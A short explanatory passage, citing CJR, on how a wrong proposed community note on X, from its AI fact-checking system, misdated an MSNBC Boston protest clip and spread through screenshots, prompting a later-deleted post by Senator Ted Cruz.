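A wrong note can also do harm without reaching "helpful" status. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a proposed note from October 2025 that wrongly claimed an MSNBC clip of a Boston protest was from 2017. X's system never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz wrote a post based on it, which he later deleted.
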